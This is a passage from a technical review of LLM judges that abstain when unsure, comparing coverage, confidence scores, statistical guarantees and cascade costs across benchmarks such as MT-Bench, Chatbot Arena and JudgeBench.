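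That paper's main subject is JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and no text. Its confidence was 1, the highest possible, on 2,332 of 4,850 items, and it was right on 97.8% of those 2,332. The threshold cannot be set any higher, so JEV cannot meet a 98% target on that mix of items.

Some of these mistakes are errors in the labels. A member of the team rechecked 26 answers from HaluEval, a dataset for detecting made-up claims, that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged. In 24 cases, the evidence did not support the label. Until they are corrected, wrong labels lower coverage just as wrong verdicts do.

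A second judge may not catch these errors either. GPT-6 and JEV were both right or both wrong on all but two of those 2,332 items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors that JEV made in a different kind of task, scoring answers against written criteria. The median verdict of three stronger language models repeated the error in 82 of them.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found a similar limit when it had four models answer questions themselves and used their agreement as the confidence score. Unanimous answers were correct 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult exam-style questions. Unanimity was the strictest setting, so a user who needed 80% accuracy on GPQA or MMLU-Pro could not have reached it by requiring more agreement.

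### What five more points cost

The extra human work at each step is the coverage lost. Out of every 100 pairs, people have to judge this many more:

| Change in target | Cascade, Chatbot Arena | Qwen-7B, MT-Bench | Llama-70B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 75% | 8.6 | | |
| 75% to 80% | 19.3 | 18.9 | 5.0 |
| 80% to 85% | 16.7 | 24.6 | 16.0 |
| 85% to 90% | 23.6 | 31.0 | 24.7 |
| 90% to 95% | | 22.8 | 47.1 |

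For a batch of 10,000 pairs, raising Llama-70B's reliability target from 90% to 95% requires another 4,710 human verdicts. Qwen-7B loses less coverage in the last step only because its coverage was already down to 24.6%.

Each increase in the target also removes fewer errors per extra human label. If human labels are treated as correct, removing one of Llama-70B's errors takes about two extra labels between 80% and 85%, four between 85% and 90%, and nine between 90% and 95%. At the stricter targets, people mostly confirm verdicts that were already right.

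A user who cares about the accuracy of the whole batch may not need the last step. With a 90% target for its own verdicts, Llama-70B accepts 54.3 of every 100 pairs and gets about 5.4 of them wrong. People label the other 45.7, so the finished set matches human labels on about 95% of pairs.

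## How coverage depends on difficulty and domain

At a fixed reliability target of 90%, the same judge can cover most of one dataset and almost none of another. The table gives the coverage that Badshah and colleagues measured with SCOPE. They report only the two smaller judges for the last two datasets.

| Dataset | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-32B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
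| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 46.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% |
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 13.9% | 20.0% | | |
| JudgeBench | 2.3% | 11.4% | | |

Qwen-14B's coverage is 78 points lower on JudgeBench than on RewardBench. Replacing Qwen-7B with Qwen-14B raises coverage by at most 30 points on any dataset, so a forecast of coverage depends at least as much on the items as on the judge.

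An item's subject is a poor guide to its difficulty. RewardBench and JudgeBench both include mathematics and code, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Badshah and colleagues do not break their results down by subject, so they give no separate figure for code, let alone for medical advice, legal drafting or student essays. A team in one of those fields would have to measure coverage on its own labelled items.

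Coverage on RewardBench is high partly because accuracy there is already close to the target. Qwen-32B matches the label on 89.4% of all pairs, so it reaches the 90% target by dropping fewer than 2% of them. Skywork-Critic, the open model trained for judging, matches the label on 90.4%. It covers 99.6% of RewardBench, but only 38.0% of MT-Bench and 39.5% of Chatbot Arena.

### Low accuracy and poor ranking

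A judge may have low coverage on a dataset because it makes many errors there, or because its confidence does not separate those errors from its correct verdicts. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks verdicts no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

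The straight-line model from the previous section helps to tell these causes apart. It predicts a coverage of α/e from the overall error rate e, and it also implies a particular AUROC. Let u be an item's place in the ranking, from 0 for the most confident item to 1 for the least. If risk at u is 2eu, the wrong verdicts have density 2u and the correct ones have density (1 − 2eu)/(1 − e). The probability that a correct verdict ranks above a wrong one is then

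AUROC = ∫₀¹ (1 − u²)(1 − 2eu)/(1 − e) du = (2/3 − e/2)/(1 − e)

A judge with a lower AUROC than this will probably have coverage below α/e, because it ranks its errors worse than the judge in the model does. The next table shows this comparison for Qwen-7B at a 90% target.

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC, model | AUROC, measured | Coverage, model | Coverage, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 52% | 59% |
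| Chatbot Arena | 76.6% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 43% | 43% |
| MT-Bench | 73.8% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 38% | 25% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.6% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 34% | 14% |
| JudgeBench | 58.2% | 0.79 | 0.58 | 24% | 2% |

The model fits coverage on Chatbot Arena, so that dataset is a convenient baseline. Coverage on JudgeBench is 41 points lower. Under the model, extra errors account for 19 of those points and poor ranking for the other 22. On PKU-SafeRLHF, poor ranking accounts for 20 points of the drop and extra errors for 9. This split is only as reliable as the model, but Qwen-14B shows the same pattern. Its predicted coverage is 31% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 25% on JudgeBench, while its actual coverage is 20% and 11%.

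How well a judge's confidence ranks its correct judgments above its wrong ones can affect coverage more than its accuracy does. Qwen-14B is more accurate on Chatbot Arena than on MT-Bench (79.0% against 76.6%), but its coverage is lower on Chatbot Arena (46.6% against 50.4%). Its AUROC, which measures this ranking, is also lower there (0.74 against 0.78).

The judging prompt may partly explain the low coverage on PKU-SafeRLHF. Badshah and colleagues describe the dataset as a comparison of harmful and safe responses, but their standard prompt does not mention safety. A judge following it could confidently prefer a response that answers a dangerous request in detail, which would be an error according to the dataset's labels. Adding harm to the prompt's criteria might raise coverage with the same judge, so the 14% to 20% coverage is a weak basis for forecasting coverage in safety review.

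### Hard items and contested items

Some pairs of answers are hard, meaning the judge fails to identify the better one, while others are contested, meaning people disagree about which is better. JudgeBench consists of hard pairs, since every question has a correct answer. In Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for whichever answer they like, so a verdict marked wrong may mean only that the judge agreed with a different group of people.

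The human panel that Jung and colleagues recruited was more divided on the pairs where their cascade abstained at a 90% target. The majority choice received 81.5% of votes on those pairs and 90.2% on accepted pairs, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁸). Abstained and accepted pairs did not differ significantly in the relative length of the answers or in how much wording the answers shared, so these surface features probably do not explain the abstentions.

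Contested pairs are still only some of the pairs on which the cascade abstains. If three people had judged every pair, the majority would always be either two thirds of the votes or all of them. An average majority of 81.5% would then mean that people were unanimous on about 44% of the abstained pairs, compared with 71% of the accepted ones. Some of that unanimity is chance, since three people choosing at random would agree a quarter of the time. Even so, many of the abstained pairs seem to have had an answer that people found clearly better.

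A stronger judge or more information can help with a hard pair, and one careful person can usually settle it. If the pair is contested, one person's verdict only adds another opinion, and a better judge can at most learn to predict which answer the majority prefers.

Coverage also depends on how a dataset records human opinion. Without abstention, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on about 79% of pairs in both TL;DR and Chatbot Arena, but at a 90% target the cascade covered 55.7% of TL;DR and only 31.8% of Chatbot Arena. TL;DR has several votes per pair, and Jung and colleagues used the majority as the label. Chatbot Arena has one vote per pair, which may be a minority opinion. Its calibration and test items also involved different chatbots, which lowered coverage somewhat, but probably not by the full 24-point gap between the datasets.

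Jung and colleagues suggest that allowing ties may also make agreement with human labels harder. At an 80% target, the cascade covered 79.1% of Chatbot Arena but 42.6% of Auto-J, which has a tie label. Without abstention, GPT-4-turbo matched only 63.2% of the Auto-J labels.

### Factual questions with web search

An item may be hard for a judge simply because the judge lacks a fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues let the judge look the fact up before it abstains. The judge decides whether a single answer to a question is true or false, without seeing the correct answer.

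Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B answered 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia, PopQA asks about people, places and works of varying fame, Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, and HotpotQA requires combining facts from several pages. The judges were Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Each answer goes through up to two steps:

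1. The judge decides from memory. The entropy of its probabilities for "True" and "False" measures its uncertainty, and if this is at or below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question and adds the titles, snippets and addresses of the top three results to the prompt. The judge decides again. If its uncertainty is now at or below a second threshold, the new verdict stands, and if not, the judge abstains.

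One question asked which North African country's flag is just green. Qwen3-8B answered "Chad", and Qwen3-14B, as the judge, at first accepted this. The search returned a description of Libya's former flag, a plain green field, and the judge reversed its verdict.

Badshah and colleagues apply the exact binomial test with δ = 0.05 to pairs of thresholds. They choose the pair that accepts the most calibration items while keeping the upper bound on risk at or below α. The table shows coverage at a 90% target, averaged over 100 random splits. The first figure in each cell is for answers by Qwen3-8B and the second is for answers by Llama-70B.

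| Judge | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39% / 37% | 1% / 0% | 4% / 9% | 3% / 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% / 44% | 87% / 6% | 4% / 11% | 2% / 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% / 46% | 89% / 4% | 26% / 7% | 5% / 5% |
| Llama-8B | 61% / 32% | 88% / 7% | 30% / 2% | 20% / 2% |

Even with search, no judge covered more than 20% of Natural Questions at this target. The benefit of search is clearer at a target of 80%, where Qwen3-8B judging its own answers covered 7% of Natural Questions from memory and 82% with search. Its coverage also rose from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, from 3% to 100% on PopQA and from 59% to 100% on TriviaQA.

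Search costs money and takes time, but the system uses it only when the judge is unsure. On TriviaQA at an 80% target, Qwen3-14B settled 45% of Qwen3-8B's answers without search, while Qwen3-4B settled 9%. Retrieving more results did not help. When Qwen3-8B judged Llama-70B's PopQA answers, coverage fell from 48% with three results to 36% with nine. Search also made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of answers, depending on the dataset. This happened most often on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, where the snippets were only partly relevant or the sources disagreed.

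### How much of the gain comes from the search results

Part of the improvement seems not to come from web search. As a control, Badshah and colleagues ran the second step with no search results in the prompt. On HotpotQA at an 80% target, Qwen3-8B covered 5% from memory, 57% with this control and 74% with real search results. Most of the rise therefore came from asking again with a different prompt. The paper's text puts the controls without search at 7% or less, which contradicts the 57% in its table. At a 90% target, the control covered slightly more of HotpotQA than the full system, 9% against 4%.

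The wording of the two prompts may explain this. The first includes a worked example with a correct answer, Paris as the capital of France, which could make a judge too ready to approve answers. The second has no example and includes an instruction to choose "False" if the search results contradict the answer. When Qwen3-8B judged its own PopQA answers from memory, it was right only 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

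On TriviaQA, the search results contributed more. At a 90% target, Qwen3-8B covered 28% of questions from memory, 38% with the empty second step and 63% with search. A better prompt is worth trying before adding search, since it costs less.

### Answers from a stronger model

The largest change in the table comes from changing the model under evaluation. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and the same questions and reliability target, PopQA coverage was 89% for Qwen3-8B's answers and 4% for Llama-70B's.

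With search, Qwen3-14B judged 88% of Qwen3-8B's answers correctly, but only 77% of Llama-70B's. Under the straight-line model, these error rates give coverage of 83% and 43%, so the extra errors explain about half of the fall in coverage. The rest must come from mistakes the judge makes with high confidence.

Without search, the judges were not consistently worse on the stronger model's answers. Qwen3-8B judged 61% of Llama-70B's PopQA answers correctly, compared with 44% of its own. Search raised these figures to 77% and 88%, so the difference in coverage comes from how much search helps. Badshah and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to the greater variety of Llama-70B's answers and the knowledge needed to check them. The top search result may also plainly contradict many of a weak model's errors, as it did in the Chad example, while a stronger model gets those questions right and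 errs on ones that a quick search cannot settle.

Better answers usually meant lower coverage, so a team that upgrades the model it is testing may need more human labels even if its judge and questions stay the same. The two smallest judges were an exception on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, where they covered slightly more of the answers from the stronger model, Llama-70B, at the 90% target, though their coverage never exceeded 11%.

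### What counts as correct, and what the bound covers

Another AI model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled the answers in this experiment instead of a person. It compared each answer with a list of reference answers, and its decision served as the correct label. Coverage here therefore depends on the judges' agreement with this grader. Three of the four judges come from the same model family as the grader, so they may share some of its tendencies.

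Coverage can depend heavily on how answers are graded. With Qwen3-14B judging Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions at an 85% target, coverage was 56% under the AI grader. It was zero both when a correct answer had to match a reference exactly and under a looser rule based on shared words. Such rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording, which can make the judge's sound verdicts look like errors. On TriviaQA, exact matching made almost no difference (97% against 98%).

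The statistical guarantee is also weaker than it appears, because the exact binomial test limits the risk for any one pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches every pair and keeps the one with the highest coverage. With 1,000 calibration items, there can be up to a million pairs (1,000 values for each threshold), and some bad pairs may pass by luck.

Badshah and colleagues also report a version that corrects for the search by dividing δ by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, the minimum number of error-free items needed to certify a 90% target rises from 29 to 160. For Qwen3-8B judging its own answers, the correction cuts coverage at that target from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA and from 87% to zero on PopQA. At an 80% target, it lowers coverage by 7 points on TriviaQA and leaves it unchanged on PopQA, but cuts it from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions.

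The correction is far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same items. Badshah and colleagues argue that a valid method could reach coverage much closer to the uncorrected figures. Average risk stayed within the target in all their experiments, but an average doesn't show how often individual calibrations missed it. Testing the pairs in an order fixed beforehand, as *Learn then Test* allows, would give a valid guarantee without dividing δ across a million pairs.

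### The criterion

The judges described so far each gave one overall verdict. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) asked four judges to score summaries from 1 to 5 separately for relevance, coherence, fluency and consistency with the source. There were eight summaries for each of 30 documents, with human scores for comparison.

The method puts a range around each judge score, wide enough to contain the human score at least 90% of the time, instead of accepting or rejecting the score. The range is the judge's score plus or minus a distance q, cut off at 1 and 5. q is set so that the required share of the gaps between judge and human scores on the calibration items are no larger than q. A range that includes all five scores gives the user no information. The table shows the average number of scores in the range.

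| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.17 | 4.51 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.82 | 3.04 | 4.97 | 4.93 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.99 | 3.62 | 4.48 | 4.76 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 3.06 | 4.47 | 4.98 | 4.99 |

Gupta and Kumar suggest trusting the judge when the range contains at most two scores and considering human review when it contains all five. Under that rule, GPT-4o-mini could settle fewer than 1% of the fluency scores, because its fluency ranges contain 4.99 scores on average. Every judge could settle a larger share of relevance scores than of fluency scores.

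Fluency may not be hard to judge, even though the ranges are wide. Gupta and Kumar note that the summaries are uniformly fluent. If people gave nearly all of them a 4 or a 5, a user could predict the human score within a narrow range without any judge. The ranges would then be wide because the judges use the scale differently from people, perhaps by marking too harshly, and a simple adjustment of their scores might correct much of the difference.

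The width of a range is also a poor confidence score for single items. For a given judge and criterion, q is the same for every item in a split, so the width depends only on the score the judge gave. With q = 1, a score of 3 always gets three values and a score of 5 always gets two. Gupta and Kumar report a correlation of 0.58 between width and the judge's actual error in the pooled data, but much of that comes from differences between criteria. Within a single criterion, the correlation is 0.34 for consistency, about 0.15 for coherence and fluency, and zero for relevance.

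Their other test gives some independent evidence that the criterion matters. They had the judges compare summaries in pairs and looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. On coherence, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge. On fluency, two thirds did when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. Cycles are likely when the summaries are nearly equal in quality, and an abstaining judge would probably pass many such pairs to human labellers.

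### More than two answers

Choosing the best of ten answers is harder than choosing the better of two. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, gave judges 5, 10 or 20 candidate answers and asked them to pick the one people preferred. With ten candidates and no abstention, GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the judges, picked the human favourite 54% to 60% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess.

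More candidates also make confidence harder to interpret. The judge's probabilities must sum to one across all the answers, so a few other good answers can lower the top probability even when the judge clearly prefers one. Li and colleagues therefore split the decision into two steps. They first use the calibration set to find how long a shortlist of the judge's top-ranked answers must be to contain the human favourite 90% of the time. The judge then picks from the shortlist, and a threshold on the top answer's lead over the runner-up limits the error at this step to 10%. Together the two steps give a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

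The next table compares this method with applying a threshold directly to all ten candidates. Both use the same kind of confidence score. HH-RLHF is a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and AlpacaEval tests how well models follow instructions.

| Dataset | Agreement, no abstention | Coverage, one step | Coverage, with shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 58% | 56% | 70% |
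| Chatbot Arena | 54% | 50% | 64% |
| HH-RLHF | 60% | 58% | 72% |
| AlpacaEval | 57% | 55% | 69% |

Li and colleagues also report that the one-step method often missed its target, and did so more often with more candidates. With Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, its guarantee success rate fell from 82% with five candidates to 50% with twenty, while the shortlist method stayed above 90%. They attribute the failures to confidence no longer rising with agreement. But as explained earlier, the exact binomial test does not require confidence to rise with agreement, so its failure to do so should lower coverage and leave the success rate at 90% or more.

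The reported figures also conflict with one another. For GPT-OSS-120B on TL;DR, the one-step method's accepted verdicts matched the human favourite 85% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across splits, but the method met the 81% target on only 76.4% of splits. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution, no more than about one split in six could miss the target, even allowing for rounding, so the success rate should be at least 83%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the 14-point gain from the shortlist is uncertain.

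The shortlist method's 81% figure holds only if the shortlist misses the human favourite no more often on accepted items than on items in general. Li and colleagues support this assumption with measurements but do not prove it.

The candidate sets are also partly artificial. The original datasets contain comparisons of two answers, and many questions had too few answers for a larger set. Li and colleagues added AI-generated answers, modelled on ones that people had not preferred so that they would not be better than the preferred answer. The label is the answer that won most often in the original votes, so nobody compared it with the added ones. Real sets of ten answers from strong models could contain several that are about equally good, and coverage on them could be much lower.

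## How better judges and confidence scores raise coverage

For a fixed reliability target and set of items, a team can raise coverage by choosing a judge that makes fewer errors or by computing confidence differently. A better confidence score moves the remaining errors to the bottom of the ranking, below the threshold, where the judge abstains.

### Equal accuracy, unequal coverage

Suppose two judges each compare the same 100 pairs and each get 80 right. The table sorts each judge's verdicts by confidence into groups of 20. The numbers are invented.

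| Confidence group | Errors, judge A | Agreement so far, A | Errors, judge B | Agreement so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 95% |
| Next 20 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 90% |
| Next 20 | 1 | 98% | 4 | 87% |
| Next 20 | 6 | 91% | 5 | 84% |
| Last 20 | 13 | 80% | 7 | 80% |

If we ignore the safety margin, judge A can accept 80 pairs at a 90% target and judge B only 40. People must label the remaining 20 pairs with judge A and 60 with judge B. AUROC, the measure of ranking from the previous section, is 0.90 for A and 0.68 for B.

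Real judges of similar accuracy also differ. These are Badshah and colleagues' results for four judges on MT-Bench at a 90% target:

| Judge | Accuracy | AUROC | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 76.6% | 0.78 | 50.4% |
| Llama-70B | 76.7% | 0.74 | 54.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 77.6% | 0.71 | 38.0% |
| Qwen-32B | 78.4% | 0.73 | 50.2% |

Neither accuracy nor AUROC fully predicts a judge's coverage. Skywork-Critic is slightly more accurate than Llama-70B, but its coverage is 16 points lower. Qwen-14B has the highest AUROC, but Llama-70B has the highest coverage. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while coverage depends on where in that ranking agreement falls to 90%. A team choosing between judges should therefore compare the judges' coverage at its own reliability target.

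Skywork-Critic, the model trained for judging, has 8 billion parameters, about as many as the general model Qwen-7B. It covers 99.6% of RewardBench, 40 points more than Qwen-7B, but only 13 points more on MT-Bench and slightly less on Chatbot Arena. Its training may have suited RewardBench better than ordinary chat.

Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer specialised model from the same series, is just as uneven across benchmarks. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues found that it was right on 94.0% of RewardBench pairs, ahead of GPT-6 at 92.5%, but on only 71.1% of JudgeBench pairs, against 93.1% for GPT-6. So high coverage on RewardBench is weak evidence that a specialised judge will save labels elsewhere.

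### Three confidence scores

Token probability is the confidence score that takes the least compute. The judge reads the pair once, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first can get a high score because of the order of the answers.

Jung and colleagues average the probabilities from several simulated annotators, each prompted with one person's past choices. With N of them, confidence is

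c = max_y (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | pair, examples from annotator j)

where y is one of the two answers.

Imitating real people is only part of why simulated annotators help. With GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, they raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72, but examples with random labels raised it to 0.71. The real labels mattered more on TL;DR, where AUROC was 0.73 for both token probability and random labels, and 0.76 with people's actual choices.

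Two-order preference entropy, the score from the Tesla example, needs two runs of the judge. The entropy formula doesn't change how the items rank, so any gain in coverage comes from averaging the results from the two orders.

One baseline in the SCOPE experiments comes close to a direct test of this gain. For this baseline, Badshah and colleagues fitted a threshold to token probabilities with no safety margin. SCOPE's margin is a single disagreement, which hardly matters with 1,000 calibration labels, so most of the difference in coverage should come from running the judge in both orders. The table gives coverage at a 90% target, with token probability first and the two-order score second.

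| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 10% / 25% | 43% / 59% | 30% / 43% |
| Qwen-14B | 57% / 50% | 83% / 89% | 53% / 47% |
| Qwen-32B | 43% / 50% | 96% / 98% | 53% / 55% |
| Llama-70B | 40% / 54% | 87% / 94% | 57% / 58% |

The two-order score gave higher coverage in ten of the twelve cases, by 2 to 16 points. The exceptions are Qwen-14B on MT-Bench and on Chatbot Arena, where the token-probability threshold missed its 90% reliability target, with average risks of 12.4% and 11.4%. If it had met the target, its coverage would have been lower than the table shows.

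Averaging the two orders can also change the verdict itself. On RewardBench, it raised Qwen-7B's accuracy from 75.7% to 80.7%. Under the straight-line model, that increase alone would add 11 points of coverage, about two thirds of the measured gain. On MT-Bench, Qwen-7B's accuracy rose by less than a point, so nearly all of its 14-point coverage gain must come from better ranking.

A practical limit is that the researchers must be able to read the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

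### Why SCOPE covered more than *Trust or Escalate*

SCOPE's lead over the version of *Trust or Escalate* that Badshah and colleagues built, mentioned earlier, varies widely with the judge. This is the coverage on MT-Bench at a 90% target:

| Judge | *Trust or Escalate* | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen-14B | 20.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen-32B | 20.1% | 50.2% |
| Llama-70B | 17.1% | 54.3% |

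The two columns differ in the confidence score, the statistical bound and the strength of the guarantee, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

The score probably matters most, because the older method's count of five votes could take only three values. Five runs count as unanimous whether each gives an answer a probability of 0.55 or 0.99, so the judge must accept or reject all unanimous pairs together. Jung and colleagues' formula averages the probabilities, so it would score these two cases 0.55 and 0.99.

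Counting votes also ranked verdicts worse than plain token probability in all six cases where Badshah and colleagues measured both. For Qwen-14B on MT-Bench, AUROC was 0.60 for the vote count and 0.70 for token probability. Jung and colleagues instead averaged probabilities, which beat token probability for all three of their judges. The version of *Trust or Escalate* in this comparison was therefore weaker than the original.

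The bound also explains some of the gap. If the judge accepts 500 calibration items, the exact test with δ = 0.1 allows errors on about 8% of them, while SCOPE allows 9.8%. For Llama-70B, tightening the target by that difference would lower coverage by roughly 8 points under the straight-line model, or by 17 points at the average slope of its measured curve between 90% and 95%. The whole gap is 37 points, so at least half of it probably comes from the confidence score.

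The exact test reduces coverage, but its guarantee applies to each calibration and not only to the average. A fair comparison of the scores would apply the exact bound to the two-order score on the same pairs. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues later combined an entropy score with that bound, but for true-or-false verdicts on factual answers.

### A learned score that misses its guarantee

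Jin and colleagues train a small neural network to compute confidence from the judge's probabilities under many sets of example labels. They train it on pairs of verdicts, one that matched the human label and one that did not, to give the matching verdict higher confidence by a set margin.

They tested it in a cascade of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B at an 85% target. With δ = 0.1, about 90% of splits should meet the target. Each cell lists coverage first, then the guarantee success rate.

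| Dataset | Token probability | Simulated annotators | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 37.6% / 86.9% | 34.1% / 90.8% | 38.4% / 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.2% / 87.1% | 51.8% / 90.2% | 56.4% / 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 43.8% / 74.9% | 45.8% / 73.6% | 47.6% / 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 58.6% / 0% | 31.0% / 46.9% | 36.9% / 51.6% |

The learned score gave higher coverage than simulated annotators on all four datasets. The largest gain was on HH-RLHF, where coverage rose from 31.0% to 36.9%. The success rate there also rose, from 46.9% to 51.6%, but was still far below 90%.

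A team that relied on the 36.9% coverage figure would have close to an even chance of accepting verdicts that agree with people less than 85% of the time. To meet the 85% target reliably, it would need a stricter threshold and would save fewer labels. If agreement varied between splits by about 2 points (an invented figure), average agreement would have to rise by about 2.5 points for 90% of splits to reach the target. Jung and colleagues' cascade lost 24 points of coverage on Chatbot Arena when the target rose from 85% to 90%. At a similar rate, coverage on HH-RLHF would fall by about 12 points, to around 25%. Simulated annotators would lose coverage too, so the learned score may well keep its lead, but neither published figure measures the labels saved when 85% agreement is guaranteed.

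Coverage can be misleading without the success rate. On HH-RLHF, for example, token probability had by far the highest coverage but missed the target in every split.

As explained earlier, the exact test should not miss its target so often just because confidence does not rise steadily with agreement, which is the explanation Jin and colleagues give. Their experiment probably differs in some way from the procedure they describe, so the coverage gains are also less certain.

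The learned score also requires a lot of labelling and computation. Training used about 3,000 extra human-labelled examples per dataset. If those labels have to be collected specially, a 5.9-point gain in coverage takes about 51,000 items to save as many labels as training used. The judge must also run on each new item once for every possible subset of the example labels. With five simulated annotators and five examples each, this takes 155 runs, compared with five for simulated annotators alone.

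A learned score may need much less human labelling than this. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trains a probe with only 41 parameters on a judge's internal states, using 256 human labels per benchmark. Confidence from internal states was a better signal for abstention than the margin between the judge's output probabilities. The gains were smaller where answer length predicted the human label less well, so the probe may partly be measuring answer length.

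### What a stronger judge buys

The judges in the SCOPE experiments are small by current standards. Results in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, by Li and colleagues, give a rough idea of how much a stronger judge can cover. GPT-6's overall accuracy and the figures given earlier for its confident errors imply that its confidence is at least 0.9 on about 86% of JudgeBench pairs and 88% of RewardBench pairs.

GPT-6 could label more than four fifths of either RewardBench or JudgeBench with at least 96% agreement, before allowing for a safety margin. Qwen-14B covered 11.4% of JudgeBench at a 90% target. JEV, the much cheaper judge, had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 77% of RewardBench pairs and 39% of JudgeBench pairs, and its error rates on those pairs were 2.1% and 6.5%, respectively.

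These confidence figures are the probabilities GPT-6 gives in its answer when asked for one per label, not its token probabilities. For the four SCOPE judges, stated confidence was no better than chance, with AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50. GPT-6's stated probabilities reached 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, so a strong judge may not need to expose its token probabilities.

The gain will probably be smaller on datasets like Chatbot Arena, where many pairs are contested.

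### Chains of judges and their cost

A cascade saves money by letting cheaper judges settle the easy pairs. Jung and colleagues compared two cascades on Chatbot Arena at an 80% target, running each judge once per pair. Cost is relative to running GPT-4 on every pair and includes only OpenAI's fees, so the open models count as free.

| System | Coverage | Guarantee success rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
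| GPT-4, no abstention | 100% | 13.9% | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 77.6% | 90.5% | 0.215 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, GPT-3.5 | 68.3% | 90.8% | 0.126 |

The cost of 0.215 looks too low. The cascade abstains on a pair only after GPT-4 has evaluated it, so the 22.4% of pairs it abstained on should alone cost 0.224, not counting any that GPT-4 accepted.

Even so, leaving out GPT-4 costs more than it saves when people label the items the judges abstain on. It lowers coverage by 9.3 points, and at the published costs it saves about one GPT-4 verdict for each extra human label. If the stronger cascade's true cost were twice as high, it would save about three. Li and colleagues paid about 1.2 cents per verdict for GPT-6, the most expensive judge they tested. An annotator earning the $15 an hour that Jung and colleagues paid makes that much in three seconds. Prompts with example labels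 are longer and would cost more, but reading two chatbot answers takes far longer than a few seconds.

Much of the money spent on a cascade goes to judging pairs that people label anyway. At an 85% target with five simulated annotators, GPT-4 settled 11% of all Chatbot Arena pairs and passed another 37% to people. About three quarters of the pairs it judged therefore still needed human labels.

Extra simulated annotators add to this spending and bring little coverage. The next table uses the same cascade at the 85% target.

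| Simulated annotators | Coverage | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.9% | 0.655 |
| 2 | 61.5% | 1.288 |
| 3 | 62.1% | 1.920 |
| 5 | 63.2% | 2.849 |

Going from one to five raises coverage by 2.3 points and more than quadruples the cost. Each human label saved takes the equivalent of about 95 more GPT-4 calls. At GPT-6's price, those calls would cost as much as paying an annotator for more than four and a half minutes. The extra calls could be worthwhile for long answers that need careful checking, but probably not for short chats.

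Cascades can also raise coverage, because one judge may have high confidence on an item where another has low confidence. In *Localize-Then-Decide*, Li and colleagues had judges pick the best of ten summaries at an 81% reliability target. With the shortlist method, cascades of three judges covered 77% to 81% of items, compared with 64% for Qwen2.5-72B alone and 70% for GPT-OSS-120B alone. All of them met the target in more than 90% of splits. Cascades without the shortlist met it in only 64% to 68% of splits.

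Some of that gain may have been available without a cascade. GPT-OSS-120B's accepted verdicts matched the human favourite 89% of the time, above the 81% target, so a lower threshold could have let it accept more items by itself. The inconsistencies in this paper's figures, described in the previous section, are another reason to treat the gain with caution.

Other cascades pass uncertain items to a stronger AI judge rather than a person. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues had JEV judge each pair in both orders and sent the uncertain pairs to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, 31% went to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of pairs, 74% went to GPT-6, and the combination was as accurate as GPT-6 alone and cost three quarters as much.

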